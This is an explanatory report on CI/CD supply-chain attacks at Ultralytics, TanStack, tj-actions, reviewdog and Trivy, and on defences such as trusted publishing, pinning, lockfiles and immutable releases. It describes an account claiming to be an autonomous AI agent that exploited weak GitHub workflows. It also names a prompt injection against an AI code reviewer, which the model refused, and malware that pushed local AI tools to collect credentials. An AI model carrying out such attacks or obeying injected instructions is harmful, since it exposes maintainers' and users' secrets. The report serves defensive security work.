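Two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, were later published without the release workflow. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, date the whole attack to 4–7 December and say that users could download the malicious packages for more than 12 hours.

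### What trusted publishing checks

A project can upload to PyPI with an API token, a long-lived key that maintainers usually store as a secret in their CI service. Trusted publishing, which Nx adopted after its own breach, replaces this key with an OIDC token. Maintainers specify on PyPI which repository and workflow file may publish the package, and can also name a protected environment.

Nesbitt cites an attack on the Python package lightning as one that trusted publishing would have stopped. In April 2026, someone used a leaked long-lived token to publish a malicious version, although nothing was wrong with the project's workflow. Most projects are still exposed to this kind of theft. Nesbitt found that only about 22% of the about 56,000 repositories that used the standard GitHub action for publishing to PyPI in May 2026 had switched to trusted publishing.

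Ultralytics had switched to trusted publishing before the attack, but this did not stop the first two malicious releases. PyPI can check which job is uploading a package, but not whether the job built it from clean files. The uploads came from the right workflow in the right repository, so every claim in their identity tokens was true. The attacker did not need to see the tokens, because the release job published the packages.

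### What the build records showed

Packages published this way can carry attestations, which are signed build records like the provenance on Nx's genuine releases. Copies go into a public log run by Sigstore, a project that provides software-signing tools.

According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), its investigators could tell from these records that the existing workflow had published the first two malicious versions, which ruled out a stolen API token. The malicious code therefore had to be in the repository or enter during the build, and they later traced it to the cache. Nesbitt says the workflow uploaded these versions with a stored token, but PyPI's account is more reliable because it is based on the records.

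The records did not list the files the job had restored, so they gave no direct evidence that the cache was involved. One commenter on GitHub's proposal suggested that attestations flag any workflow that reads from a cache. Such a flag would give investigators a place to look, though it would not show that a package was malicious.

The last two versions had no attestations, and nothing in the source repository matched them. PyPI concluded that the attacker used an API token still available to the workflow, possibly left over from before Ultralytics adopted trusted publishing.

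Ultralytics had switched to trusted publishing, which is safer, but its old PyPI token still worked. If the maintainers had revoked the token when they switched, the second wave would have failed and their own releases would have continued as before. PyPI lets projects keep both methods because some build services do not support trusted publishing. After the attack, PyPI opened a task to identify tokens that go unused while a project releases through trusted publishing, since the owner can probably revoke them.

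The same problem affected axios, an npm package, in 2026. According to VentureBeat (2026), the project had set up trusted publishing but kept an old token, which npm used instead of OIDC. The malicious versions had no provenance. In 2024, PyPI had hoped that installation tools would identify which build records a project should have and make it obvious when they were missing. More than a year later, npm still had no check that would reject a package without them.

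### TanStack, 2026: valid records on malicious packages

A better-documented attack in May 2026 combined a poisoned cache with the theft of an OIDC token. The target was TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes on 11 May. OSV's advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) gives the same figures and confirms that the attacker did not modify the release workflow.

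The attacker got in through a workflow that measured how a proposed change affected the size of TanStack's packages. It used `pull_request_target` and built the fork's code. The workflow's author knew this code was untrusted and therefore ran it in a job intended to have read-only permissions, posting the results from a separate job. But read-only permissions do not restrict cache writes, so the job could still write to the cache that the release workflow used.

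| Time on 11 May (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:49 | The attacker opens a pull request |
| 11:11 | The attacker adds the malicious code, and the size-measuring job runs it |
| 11:29 | The job saves a 1.1 GB cache entry under the key that the release workflow will look up |
| 11:31 | The attacker removes every change from the pull request and closes it |
| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated fix, which starts the release workflow |
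| 19:20 | The first malicious versions reach npm |
| 19:26 | A second run of the release workflow leads to another set |

A maintainer who opened the pull request that afternoon would have seen no changed files. The cache entry was still there, and when the release workflow restored it almost eight hours later, the attacker's programs ran during the build.

These programs broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. But the job already had permission to request an OIDC token, and the malware obtained one and uploaded the packages to npm itself. TanStack writes in one place that the malware used the job's permission to request the token, and in another that it read the token from the runner program's memory. Either method would have worked. The memory-reading script was copied directly from the March 2025 attack on the GitHub action tj-actions.

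The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance, according to Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026). Missing provenance had helped Nx's team recognise forged releases in 2025, but checking it would have reassured a TanStack user. Lupin & Holmes, a security firm, also says its tool had flagged the weakness 25 days earlier. The firm has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the dangerous combination was visible in TanStack's public workflow files.

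TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases and learned of them from an outside researcher at about 19:50. It believes it was lucky that the malware broke the tests, since an attack that didn't break them might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Removing the packages was slow because npm does not let maintainers delete a version that other packages depend on. TanStack could mark the versions as deprecated but had to ask npm's staff to take them down.

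The malware collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and SSH keys from machines that installed the packages, and tried to infect other packages the victims maintained. One victim was Grafana Labs, which had earlier needed to replace keys after the CircleCI breach. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* says that the security company Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the code delivered to users. Nesbitt reports that in the same month, attackers also used a poisoned cache and a stolen OIDC token against two Python packages, mistralai and guardrails-ai.

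### Closing the route through the cache

GitHub changed the rule on 26 June 2026, about six weeks after the TanStack attack. A job that would normally use the default branch's cache now gets read-only access to it if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the job. This would have prevented the poisoning at both Ultralytics and TanStack without either project changing a workflow. According to GitHub, an affected job logs a warning and continues without saving to the cache, so the main effect on maintainers is slower builds.

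Jobs that start on a push, on a schedule or by hand can still write to the default branch's cache. If a nightly build installs a malicious dependency, the dependency can poison the cache for the next release. GitHub has proposed a setting called `cache-mode` that lets a workflow's author give a job write, read or no access to the cache. The cache service would enforce the choice, so code in the job could not override it. GitHub added support for the setting to its caching action on 15 July. Jobs would keep write access by default, so the setting would protect only projects that change it.

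The surest protection is for the release job not to restore a cache. PyPI advised publishers in 2024 to avoid shared caches when building and releasing packages. Release builds take longer without a cache, but most projects release far less often than they test. TanStack has since turned off all its GitHub Actions caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. For projects that must use a cache, GitHub recommends signing its contents and verifying the signature before use.

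Many projects had not followed PyPI's advice. In May 2026, Nesbitt scanned the workflow files of Python projects and found 15,371 repositories in which a privileged job appeared to restore a cache that a less privileged job could write to. Of these, 1,348 also used a dangerous trigger such as `pull_request_target`. These figures are upper limits because the scanner could not detect protections set outside the workflow files. They also predate GitHub's June change, which should have blocked this attack route in many of the 1,348.

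Nesbitt also recommends building the package in one job and publishing it from another that does little more than download and upload the finished file. Malware in the build job then cannot request a publishing token, as the malware at TanStack did. It can still alter the package before the second job publishes it, as happened at Ultralytics, so the build job also needs to avoid restored caches. Requiring a person to approve each release would help less against this attack, because the reviewer at TanStack would have seen a legitimate fix and probably approved it.

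### When the registry trusts the repository too much

Trusted publishing also makes control of the repository more valuable to attackers. On 9 September 2026, someone used a stolen maintainer account to change the release workflow of a small npm package, `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, and publish malware with valid provenance. Provenance shows where a package was built but doesn't establish that its source is trustworthy, as the security company CloudSEK pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. The malicious version remained the latest for about 35 minutes.

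In another case, the npm registry identified trusted repositories by name, although GitHub's OIDC tokens also contain each repository's permanent number. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository without updating npm, a stranger could often register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename, and publish the package. Researchers at Bloom Security demonstrated this on their own package and counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). They did not know whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

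Bloom reported it on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say in its statement whether this also covers configurations that projects had used before the change.

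## tj-actions, 2025: a shared build step reads runners' memory

The script that read the runner's memory at TanStack in 2026 came from an attack fourteen months earlier. In March 2025, someone took control of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a GitHub action that lists the files a pull request or commit has changed. For most of a day, the altered action searched runners' memory for secrets and printed them in the job's log. Workflows that used the action fetched the new code automatically, so the attacker did not have to break into the projects that ran them.

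### How a version tag changes under its users

A workflow names an action by its repository and a version, for example `tj-actions/changed-files@v39`. The version is usually a Git tag, a label attached to one commit. Each time the workflow runs, GitHub looks up the tag and downloads whichever commit it points to.

Anyone who can write to the action's repository can move a tag to another commit. After publishing version 4.2, maintainers typically move the `v4` tag to it, so that workflows using `v4` get the fixes without being edited. A thief who has a maintainer's credentials can move the tag too, as one did with trivy-action in 2026. Every workflow that uses the tag then runs the thief's code with the workflow's token and secrets, although nothing in the user's repository has changed.

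### A token left in a SpotBugs workflow

*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (Gil, Hahami and colleagues, for Unit 42) traces the theft back to SpotBugs, a tool that finds bugs in Java programs. On 28 November 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer added their own personal access token to a workflow they were having trouble with in one of the project's smaller repositories. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger. Eight days later, the attacker stole the token by sending a pull request with an altered build script, which the workflow ran.

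The attacker seems not to have used the token for three months. On 11 March 2025, they used it to invite a throwaway account to SpotBugs' main repository. Two minutes later, that account pushed a branch with a new workflow, which encrypted all the repository's secrets and saved them as an artifact for the attacker to download. The branch existed for one second, but that was long enough for GitHub to start the workflow.

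One of those secrets was the token of another SpotBugs maintainer, which also worked in reviewdog, a project the maintainer contributed to that reports the findings of code-checking tools on pull requests. At 18:42 UTC the same day, the attacker moved the `v1` tag of `reviewdog/action-setup` to a malicious commit. The tag pointed to clean code again at 20:31, probably because the attacker moved it back to avoid notice.

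GitHub makes commits in a fork reachable through the original repository, so the attacker could write the malicious commit in a fork and point reviewdog's tag at it without adding it to any reviewdog branch. The account that owned the fork later disappeared, and GitHub's audit log does not record tag changes for organisations on its free plan, so reviewdog's maintainers had very little evidence to find.

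Adnan Khan, who had helped break into PyTorch's runners in 2023, was the first to suggest that the tj-actions attack had come through reviewdog. He suspected that the attacker got in because reviewdog automatically invited contributors and gave them write access, and reviewdog's owner agreed that this was possible. Investigators found the stolen token only later. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote before Unit 42 had traced the earlier steps, and said only that the reviewdog breach "potentially" made the tj-actions breach possible. SecurityWeek reports that Unit 42's parent company has since confirmed its findings with the maintainers of reviewdog and SpotBugs.

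### Two actions deep

The maintainers of `tj-actions/changed-files` had a workflow that used another of their actions, `tj-actions/eslint-changed-files`, which in turn used `reviewdog/action-setup`. When that workflow ran the malicious version of `reviewdog/action-setup`, the attacker obtained a personal access token belonging to the bot account that helped maintain the project. The token had write access to the `changed-files` repository.

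A job that checks code style has no obvious need for such a token. If the maintainers had kept it out of that job, the malicious code could have stolen only the other secrets the job held. They later revoked the token and said they would stop using personal access tokens in all their projects, according to SC Media.

### The evidence that Coinbase was the first target

On 7 March, a developer at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase added version `v39` of `changed-files` to a workflow in agentkit, a public toolkit for AI agents that use blockchains. The attacker used throwaway accounts to copy agentkit on 12 and 13 March and experiment with that workflow. The attacker also used one of the accounts to practise creating and deleting a `v39` tag in a fork of `changed-files`.

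Gil and colleagues then found a malicious commit in `changed-files` whose code looked specifically for the agentkit repository. A log showed that agentkit's workflow had downloaded and run this commit at 15:10 UTC on 14 March. Together, these findings leave little doubt that the attacker was after Coinbase. Researchers at Wiz reached the same conclusion, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The attacker obtained a token that could write to agentkit, but Coinbase says the attack did no damage. A maintainer removed the workflow at 16:37, after a security researcher warned the company. At 16:57, the attacker moved the `changed-files` tags to a different malicious commit, which would run for everyone who used the action. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counts 361 tagged versions of the action.

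The attacker had disguised this commit as the work of Renovate, a bot that proposes dependency updates. They added it to one of the real bot's pull requests, which the project merged automatically, so no one had to approve it.

In SC Media's *GitHub Action attack initially set sights on Coinbase*, Omer Gil says the attacker decided on the wider attack after Coinbase had dealt with the first one. The twenty-minute gap fits that explanation, but the attacker's motive is unknown. Gil and his colleagues could not explain why someone who had worked quietly for months would suddenly print stolen secrets where the victims could see them, and they do not know whether the attacker had singled out other organisations. One of their hypotheses is that the attacker spent the three months watching which projects adopted `changed-files` and waiting for a valuable one.

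### Reading the runner program's memory

When the altered action ran, it downloaded a script from GitHub's site for sharing text snippets and ran it with administrator rights, which GitHub's hosted Linux runners allow. According to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory, the script read the memory of Runner Worker, the process that runs the job.

According to GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, the runner keeps each value in memory with its name and a label showing whether it is secret. The script searched for the entries marked secret. The runner probably needs this label for masking, so the attacker could find secrets using the same label that masking depends on.

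Reading the runner's memory gave the attacker more than Codecov's altered script had collected in 2021, because that script could read only the environment variables of its own step. In the tj-actions attack, an earlier step that used `changed-files` could expose a publishing key meant only for the job's last step.

The script then encoded its findings twice in base64, which represents any data using 64 ordinary characters, and printed the result. Base64 uses no key, so anyone can decode it with standard tools. Masking missed the secrets because their original values no longer appeared in the text. A runner could also search for the base64 version of each secret, which may be why the attacker encoded everything twice, but no filter can search for every possible way to rewrite a value.

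The security company StepSecurity detected the attack because its monitoring tool flagged a runner's unexpected connection to the site that hosted the script. An egress filter that blocked this site would have prevented the theft by stopping the download. But once the script had run and printed secrets to the log, a filter could not have kept them from leaving, because every runner has to be able to send its log to GitHub.

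### Anyone could read the logs

StepSecurity found no evidence that the altered action sent secrets to an outside server, according to Information Security Buzz, so the attacker apparently had to collect them from the logs. On a public project, anyone could read those logs. A stranger who knew what the encoded text looked like could search for it and decode it without the attacker's skill.

The number of people who might have copied a leaked key kept growing until its owner deleted the log, and deleting the log did not remove copies already made. CISA therefore told owners to treat exposed secrets as compromised and rotate them immediately. Researchers at the software company Chainguard published a tool for owners to search their logs.

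Private projects were much safer in this attack. The script also printed their secrets, but only people with access to the repository could read the log. If the attacker had sent the secrets to a server, as the Codecov attacker did, private projects' secrets would have leaked too.

### 23,000 users and a few hundred leaks

GitHub's advisory says the attack affected more than 23,000 repositories. SC Media initially reported that all of them had leaked their secrets, confusing the number of users with the number of victims. Two security companies later examined public logs and found far fewer leaks. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives the figures from one, Endor Labs.

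| | Endor Labs | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories that referred to the action | 5,416 | about 14,000 |
| Ran it during the attack | 614 repositories | 1,104 workflow runs |
| Showed signs of the attack in their logs | 218 repositories leaked secrets | 276 workflow runs |

Timing explains most of the difference. The attacker moved the tags late on a Friday afternoon, and GitHub removed the action at about 14:00 UTC on Saturday, according to BeyondMachines. Only projects that ran a build in those 21 hours were at risk, and many developers do not work on Saturdays. Endor Labs counted about one repository in nine that ran the action during the attack. Some of those had pinned it to a safe commit, and others had run it before the attacker finished moving the tags. The script also worked only on Linux runners.

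These counts are probably too low. They leave out private repositories, and 256 of the runs that GitGuardian wanted to check no longer had logs, because their owners had followed the advice to delete them. Even if all of those runs had leaked secrets, the total would still be a small fraction of 23,000.

Most of the leaked secrets were short-lived, which further limited the damage. Of the 603 that GitGuardian found, 466 were temporary GitHub tokens. These expire when the job ends, so an attacker who has to search through logs will usually find them too late. The other 137 included AWS keys, Docker Hub credentials and personal access tokens, which work until they expire or somebody revokes them. Only 1% of all the secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them. The company credits the owners' quick response, although most of the secrets would have expired anyway.

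Gil and colleagues counted 3,047 public repositories that depended directly on `reviewdog/action-setup`, and almost 160,000 at the third level of dependency, through actions that use other actions. A repository could have leaked secrets only if it ran the affected code during the attack, so the larger figure is a poor guide to the harm, but it does show how many projects can depend on an action that their maintainers never chose.

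### What pinning would have stopped

A workflow can name an action by a commit's hash instead of a tag. The two lines below refer to the same version of GitHub's own checkout action:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v7.0.1
- uses: actions/checkout@3d3c42e5aac5ba805825da76410c181273ba90b1 # v7.0.1
```

Git calculates the hash from the commit's content, so nobody can attach it to different code. The comment at the end of the second line shows readers which version the hash represents, and GitHub ignores it.

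A project that had pinned `changed-files` to a clean commit before 14 March kept running that commit throughout the attack. Pinning would also have protected Coinbase, but it would not have prevented the theft of the SpotBugs token, which the attacker stole through a pull request rather than a moved tag.

Pinning can also preserve malicious code. A workflow pinned to the newest `changed-files` commit during the attack would have kept using that commit after the project repaired its tags, while workflows that used tags got clean code again automatically. According to GitHub's advisory, anyone who pinned the malicious commit should update at once. A tool that automatically proposes new hashes can also propose a malicious one, so it's safer to wait a few days before accepting a new version.

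A reviewer also can't assume that a hash refers to the maintainers' own work. A fork's commits are reachable through the original repository, so a line that begins with `reviewdog/action-setup` can point to code that reviewdog's maintainers have never seen.

The most serious gap in pinning involves actions that use other actions. Even if tj-actions had pinned `eslint-changed-files` in its workflow, the pinned code would still have referenced `reviewdog/action-setup` by its `v1` tag, and GitHub would have fetched the malicious version. Pinning prevents this only if the author of every action in the chain also pins the actions it uses. It also does not cover programs that an action downloads while it runs, as Codecov's action did.

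Finally, somebody has to update the hashes, or the project will miss security fixes. In its security plans for the year, GitHub (2026) conceded that hashes are "hard to manage at scale" and that nested actions remain hidden. These difficulties probably explain why so many projects used tags even though GitHub recommended hashes. GitGuardian found that only 30% of the workflow changes it examined pinned `changed-files` to a commit. That figure covers users of one action in the six months up to the attack, so it is weak evidence of how common pinning is in late 2026.

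### From advice to enforcement

Since August 2025, administrators have been able to require that actions be pinned to full commit hashes. Under this policy, a workflow fails if it tries to use an unpinned action (GitHub, 2025). Administrators can also block a particular action or version, which would have let a company block `changed-files` everywhere while its developers were still looking for the workflows that used it. Some organisations require pinning. Lullabot's *Always pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash* (2026) records the web development company's decision to do so and tells administrators to enforce it through GitHub's policy.

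GitHub's newer answer is a lockfile, a list of the exact commits that a workflow may use. According to GitHub (2026), the feature became generally available on 28 October 2026, two weeks after its public preview. A command-line tool creates the list, which also covers actions that other actions use. The workflow can keep its readable tags, and GitHub runs the recorded commits even if somebody moves the tags. Dependabot updates the list when it proposes a new version, and administrators can make lockfiles compulsory.

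A lockfile would have closed the route through reviewdog if tj-actions had created it before 11 March, because GitHub would have kept running the old commit of `reviewdog/action-setup`, two actions deep. Lockfiles also remove much of the inconvenience of hashes. In *Lock your GitHub Actions*, van Kemenade (2026) shows how the tool replaced the hashes in his workflow with version tags. But maintainers have to set it up for each workflow, and very few can have done so yet. GitHub (2026) also warns that a lockfile does not show that the recorded code is safe, so maintainers still need to review an action before locking it.

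An action's publisher can stop anyone from moving its tags. GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025) describes a setting that locks the tag and attached files of each new release. Someone who steals the publisher's token cannot move a locked tag, and releases already locked stay locked if the publisher turns the setting off. GitHub's *Immutable releases* adds that nobody can reuse the tag's name, even after deleting the release or deleting and recreating the repository. The developers of Yii, a web framework, have turned the setting on for all their repositories.

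| How a workflow names an action | If a thief moves that action's tag | If a thief moves the tag of an action it uses |
|---|---|---|
| By an ordinary tag | runs the new code | runs the new code |
| By hash | keeps the old code | runs the new code, unless the author pinned it |
| By tag, with a lockfile | keeps the old code | keeps the old code |
| By the tag of an immutable release | the thief cannot move it | runs the new code, unless the author pinned it or that release is immutable too |

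The setting that makes releases immutable did not exist in March 2025. If tj-actions had been able to publish all its versions as immutable releases, the attacker could not have redirected them. The attacker could still have published a new version, but users would have had to choose it. The setting protects only what a publisher releases after turning it on, so older releases stay movable unless the publisher republishes them.

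Locking releases also conflicts with the custom of moving a short tag such as `v4` to the latest release. A publisher who keeps the custom has to leave the short tag unlocked, so a workflow that refers to that tag gets no protection from the locked releases. Coinbase's workflow used a short tag, `v39`.

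## Trivy, 2026: a stolen token survives the clean-up

A year after the tj-actions attack, someone moved the version tags of another popular action, which runs Trivy. Trivy is Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known vulnerabilities in container images, code and configuration files. In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) counts more than 10,000 GitHub workflows that refer to the action. The attacker's access came from a theft three weeks earlier, which Aqua had discovered, announced and tried to clean up.

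### An account that called itself an autonomous agent

Most accounts attribute the earlier theft to hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that appeared on 20 February 2026. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5", one of Anthropic's AI models, and asked for cryptocurrency donations. *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma's 2026 analysis for the security company StepSecurity, reports that the profile also claimed the agent compared workflows with a list of 47 known weaknesses, checked the matches and exploited them without help. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* adds that the account claimed to have scanned 47,391 repositories.

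The account's behaviour fits that description. It attacked at least seven projects in about ten days and adapted its method to each project's workflow. At awesome-go, a popular list of software written in Go, it opened six pull requests in 18 hours, refining the attack until the last two worked. The security company BoostSecurity says the attacker used OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a computer.

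But a person with an ordinary scanner and a few scripts could have sent the same pull requests, and the statements about the model come from the account itself. Datadog, one of the targets, describes the attacker as an AI agent but reports the use of Opus 4.5 only as the attacker's claim. The Open Source Security Foundation's advisory, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), calls the campaign autonomous but gives no evidence.

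BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes a second account that tried the same kind of attack on a New Relic test repository on 27 January, more than three weeks before hackerbot-claw existed. Based on Aqua's audit log, a Trivy maintainer wrote that the two accounts were "likely the same attacker". An AI agent may well have done much of the work in late February, but nobody has shown which model it used or how closely a person directed it.

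### Seven or eight targets, and four to six successes

None of the weaknesses was new. Three of the attacks got a privileged job to run files from the attacker's fork, and three others hid commands in a branch name or file name that a workflow pasted into a shell script. Several workflows started when someone posted a particular comment on a pull request, and at least two of those did not check who wrote it.

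| Target | Weakness | Result, according to Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | a `pull_request_target` job ran a script from the fork | confirmed, with theft of a token that could write to the repository |
| Akri, a cloud software project | a comment from anyone started a script from the fork | confirmed |
| Trivy | a `pull_request_target` job ran a set-up step from the fork | confirmed, with theft of a personal access token |
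| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | a shell script included the branch name | likely, because a step that should take milliseconds took over two and a half minutes |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | a shell script included file names | likely, because of a similar delay and a quick emergency repair |
| RustPython, a version of Python | a shell script included the branch name | partial, because the shell ran the command but could not decode the rest |
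| Ambient Code's platform | an AI reviewer read instructions from the fork | failed, because the AI model refused them |

Sharma gives three different totals in one article: at least four of seven targets, at least six, and five of seven. The table accounts for the last two. Its three confirmed and two likely cases make five, and RustPython makes six. SC Media writes that the bot compromised at least half a dozen projects, but its list includes Ambient Code, where the attack failed. BoostSecurity lists eight targets because it includes a second Datadog repository.

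The sources also give different dates for the campaign. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) puts it between 21 and 28 February. Sharma has it continuing until 2 March, when he says the account attacked RustPython.

Datadog repaired its workflow within nine hours. It allowed only members and owners of the organisation to start the job with a comment, moved the file names into environment variables, and made the token read-only in eight workflow files. The repair followed advice that GitHub had been giving for years.

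### The token was probably gone before the bot arrived

Trivy's vulnerable workflow compared a pull request's programming interface with the existing one. The workflow used `pull_request_target`, which gives an outsider's pull request the project's own rights, so an attacker could change a set-up step in a fork and use it to reach Aqua's secrets. BoostSecurity's scanner flagged the workflow on 29 November 2025, but it was still running three months later.

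Robert, in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, passes on a timeline that a maintainer drew from Aqua's audit log. Combined with what BoostSecurity, Sharma and Proulx found, it gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February, 00:19 | MegaGame10418 adds malicious code to a pull request, which starts the workflow, and closes the request 17 seconds later |
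| 27 February, 00:27 | The attacker's collection address receives its last delivery |
| 27 February, 12:01 | Somebody begins using a stolen Aqua token on GitHub |
| 28 February, 03:28 | The workflow runs code from hackerbot-claw's own pull request |
| 28 February, 03:47 | Somebody uses the stolen token to deface Trivy's front page |
| 28 February, 06:08 | The first of six scheduled jobs that need the token fails |
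| 1 March, 00:14 | A script begins deleting Trivy's releases |
| 1 March, 00:27 | The attacker renames the repository, hides it and puts an empty one in its place |
| 1 March, 18:06 | The scheduled jobs work again |

The first GitHub account is more likely than hackerbot-claw to have stolen the token, since the audit log records somebody using it 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's pull request ran. The first account's code read the runner's memory, as the tj-actions script had. StepSecurity and Snyk, another security company, instead attribute the theft to hackerbot-claw and date it to 28 February.

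The token was a personal access token belonging to aqua-bot, the service account that automated much of Aqua's open-source work. At least 33 workflows used it. Proulx infers from the attacker's later actions that it had write access to repositories across the organisation, so a flaw in one minor workflow exposed unrelated projects.

The deletion removed every release from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1, a total of 178 according to the security company ARMO. Builds that downloaded Trivy from GitHub began to fail. Aqua restored the repository that evening from a clean copy, published a new version and removed the vulnerable workflow. The maintainers found no changes to the source code.

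The attacker had also published two malicious versions of Trivy's VS Code extension. Much like the Nx malware, they tried to get AI tools on the developer's machine to collect credentials. The attacker published them through Open VSX, a marketplace that has its own publishing tokens. So by 27 February the attacker probably held at least two of Aqua's credentials, and replacing aqua-bot's token alone would not have been enough.

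The six failed jobs support the same conclusion. Proulx reads them as a sign that Aqua replaced aqua-bot's token around 06:08 on 28 February. Hackerbot-claw claimed that it had revoked the token, which would also have made the jobs fail. Either way, the token no longer worked when somebody deleted the releases 18 hours later. The maintainers say that person used a stolen token, so the simplest explanation is that the attacker had another one.

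### How an intruder collects the replacements

Aqua announced the theft on 1 March and began rotating its credentials, but it did not revoke them all at the same time. Snyk quotes the Trivy team's later admission that "the process wasn't atomic, and attackers may have been privy to refreshed tokens". The formal advisory says the rotation took a few days.

Replacing credentials one at a time is dangerous because the new ones usually go into the same store as the old ones. As long as one stolen token with write access still works, an intruder can push a workflow that reads each replacement once it is stored.

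The attacker used this method on the evening of 19 March, during the second attack. Aqua says its team had contained that attack by about 20:38 UTC. At 21:31, somebody used the aqua-bot account to add a workflow to tfsec, another Aqua project, dump the repository's secrets with it, and then remove it. *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (ramimac, 2026) reports that the same thing happened at traceeshark at 21:35 and at trivy-action a minute later.

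Suppose a maintainer had stored a new Docker Hub password in tfsec at 21:00 that evening and planned to revoke aqua-bot's token at 22:00. The workflow pushed at 21:31 could have read the new password. Revoking the token at 22:00 would have locked the intruder out of GitHub, but the Docker Hub password would still have worked. In this example the old and new credentials overlap for only an hour, whereas Aqua's overlapped for days in early March.

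The attacker may not have survived the first clean-up this way. The advisory says only that the attacker "could have" taken new secrets during the rotation. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives a slightly different reason, that the rotation was not comprehensive and some stolen credentials remained valid. Wiz also blames unrotated credentials, and Microsoft (2026) writes that Aqua had not fully remediated the first incident. The explanations are compatible, because an intruder could use one credential that was still valid to collect the new ones.

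Proulx first wrote that Aqua had never replaced aqua-bot's token, but withdrew this after Adnan Khan pointed out the failed jobs. Proulx still considered it unclear how the attacker got back in. Aqua has not identified the credential, and Robert complains that it has not said how many credentials it missed or why.

### 19 March: a release job builds the malware

At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker tagged their own commit in Trivy's repository as version `v0.69.4`. The commit carried a real maintainer's name and changed only the workflow that builds releases. The new tag started that workflow automatically.

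The altered workflow pinned `actions/checkout` to the full hash of a commit that the attacker had made, probably in a fork, as in the reviewdog attack. A reviewer would have taken the full hash for good practice. The counterfeit action downloaded malicious source files from a domain that misspelled Aqua's name. The job compiled them into Trivy and published the result on GitHub, in three container registries and as Linux packages.

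Users who compiled Trivy from source got a clean program because the malicious files existed only on the runner. This also protected people who installed it through Homebrew, a package manager that builds Trivy from source. Proulx at first reported that Homebrew users were not protected, then corrected the report.

The malicious version was available for about three hours. The release job also exposed its secrets to the counterfeit action, including Docker Hub credentials, AWS credentials and the private key that signs Trivy's Linux packages.

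### 76 of 77 tags

Around the same time, the attacker moved the tags of two actions, trivy-action (which runs a scan) and setup-trivy (which installs Trivy). All seven tags of setup-trivy pointed to malicious code for about four hours.

Sources disagree about how many trivy-action tags became malicious. Coopersmith (2026), in *Trivy github actions repo compromised, infostealer added*, repeats the security company Socket's count of 75 out of 76, and Proulx uses it too. Aqua's advisory GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23, published as GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), gives 76 out of 77. Aqua's figure is preferable because the company owns the repository and its audit log, although its blog post also gives 75 in a passage that draws on outside research. The tags stayed malicious for about 12 hours, until 05:40 the next morning.

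The attacker gave each forged commit the author, dates and message of the genuine commit that the tag had pointed to before, so the version history looked normal. But the forged commits lacked GitHub's signature, and one dated 2021 followed a commit from March 2026.

Only version 0.35.0 was unaffected. Aqua had turned on immutable releases for trivy-action on 4 March, before publishing that version, so nobody could move its tag. Aqua also suggests that the attacker avoided 0.35.0 because it already pointed to the commit the forgeries were based on.

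The same feature then complicated the repair. GitHub displayed the moved tags as immutable, perhaps because the attacker had published locked releases from them. An immutable release preserves whatever its tag points to when it is published, including malware. The maintainers could delete the bad tags but not reuse their names, so they republished the old versions with a "v" before the number. Users who wanted to stay on an old version had to edit their workflows.

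Workflows that pinned trivy-action to the hash of a safe commit kept running safe code, except for some that used a commit from before 9 April 2025. Those older versions fetched setup-trivy by tag, so workflows using them ran the malicious setup-trivy if they built during the four hours when it was compromised.

### What the scanner took from its users

The malicious action stole secrets before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. On GitHub's hosted runners, it read the runner program's memory. On self-hosted runners, it searched more than 50 places for cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and queried the cloud metadata service.

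Unlike the tj-actions script, this malware encrypted what it found so that only the attacker could read it, and sent it to the misspelled domain. An egress filter that allowed only approved addresses would have blocked the transfer. If the transfer failed and the job held a personal access token, the malware uploaded the encrypted file to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, and a filter would usually have allowed that upload.

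The malicious Trivy program checked whether it was running in GitHub Actions. If not, it treated the machine as a developer's computer and installed a background program that regularly checked a remote address for more software to run. Deleting Trivy did not remove the background program.

There is no full count of victims. StepSecurity examined 767 public repositories and found compromised runs in 45, according to a summary on daily.dev. Five of those repositories exposed secrets such as AWS keys or Docker Hub tokens. The sample leaves out private repositories, where companies are likely to keep more valuable keys.

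### A third intrusion on 22 March

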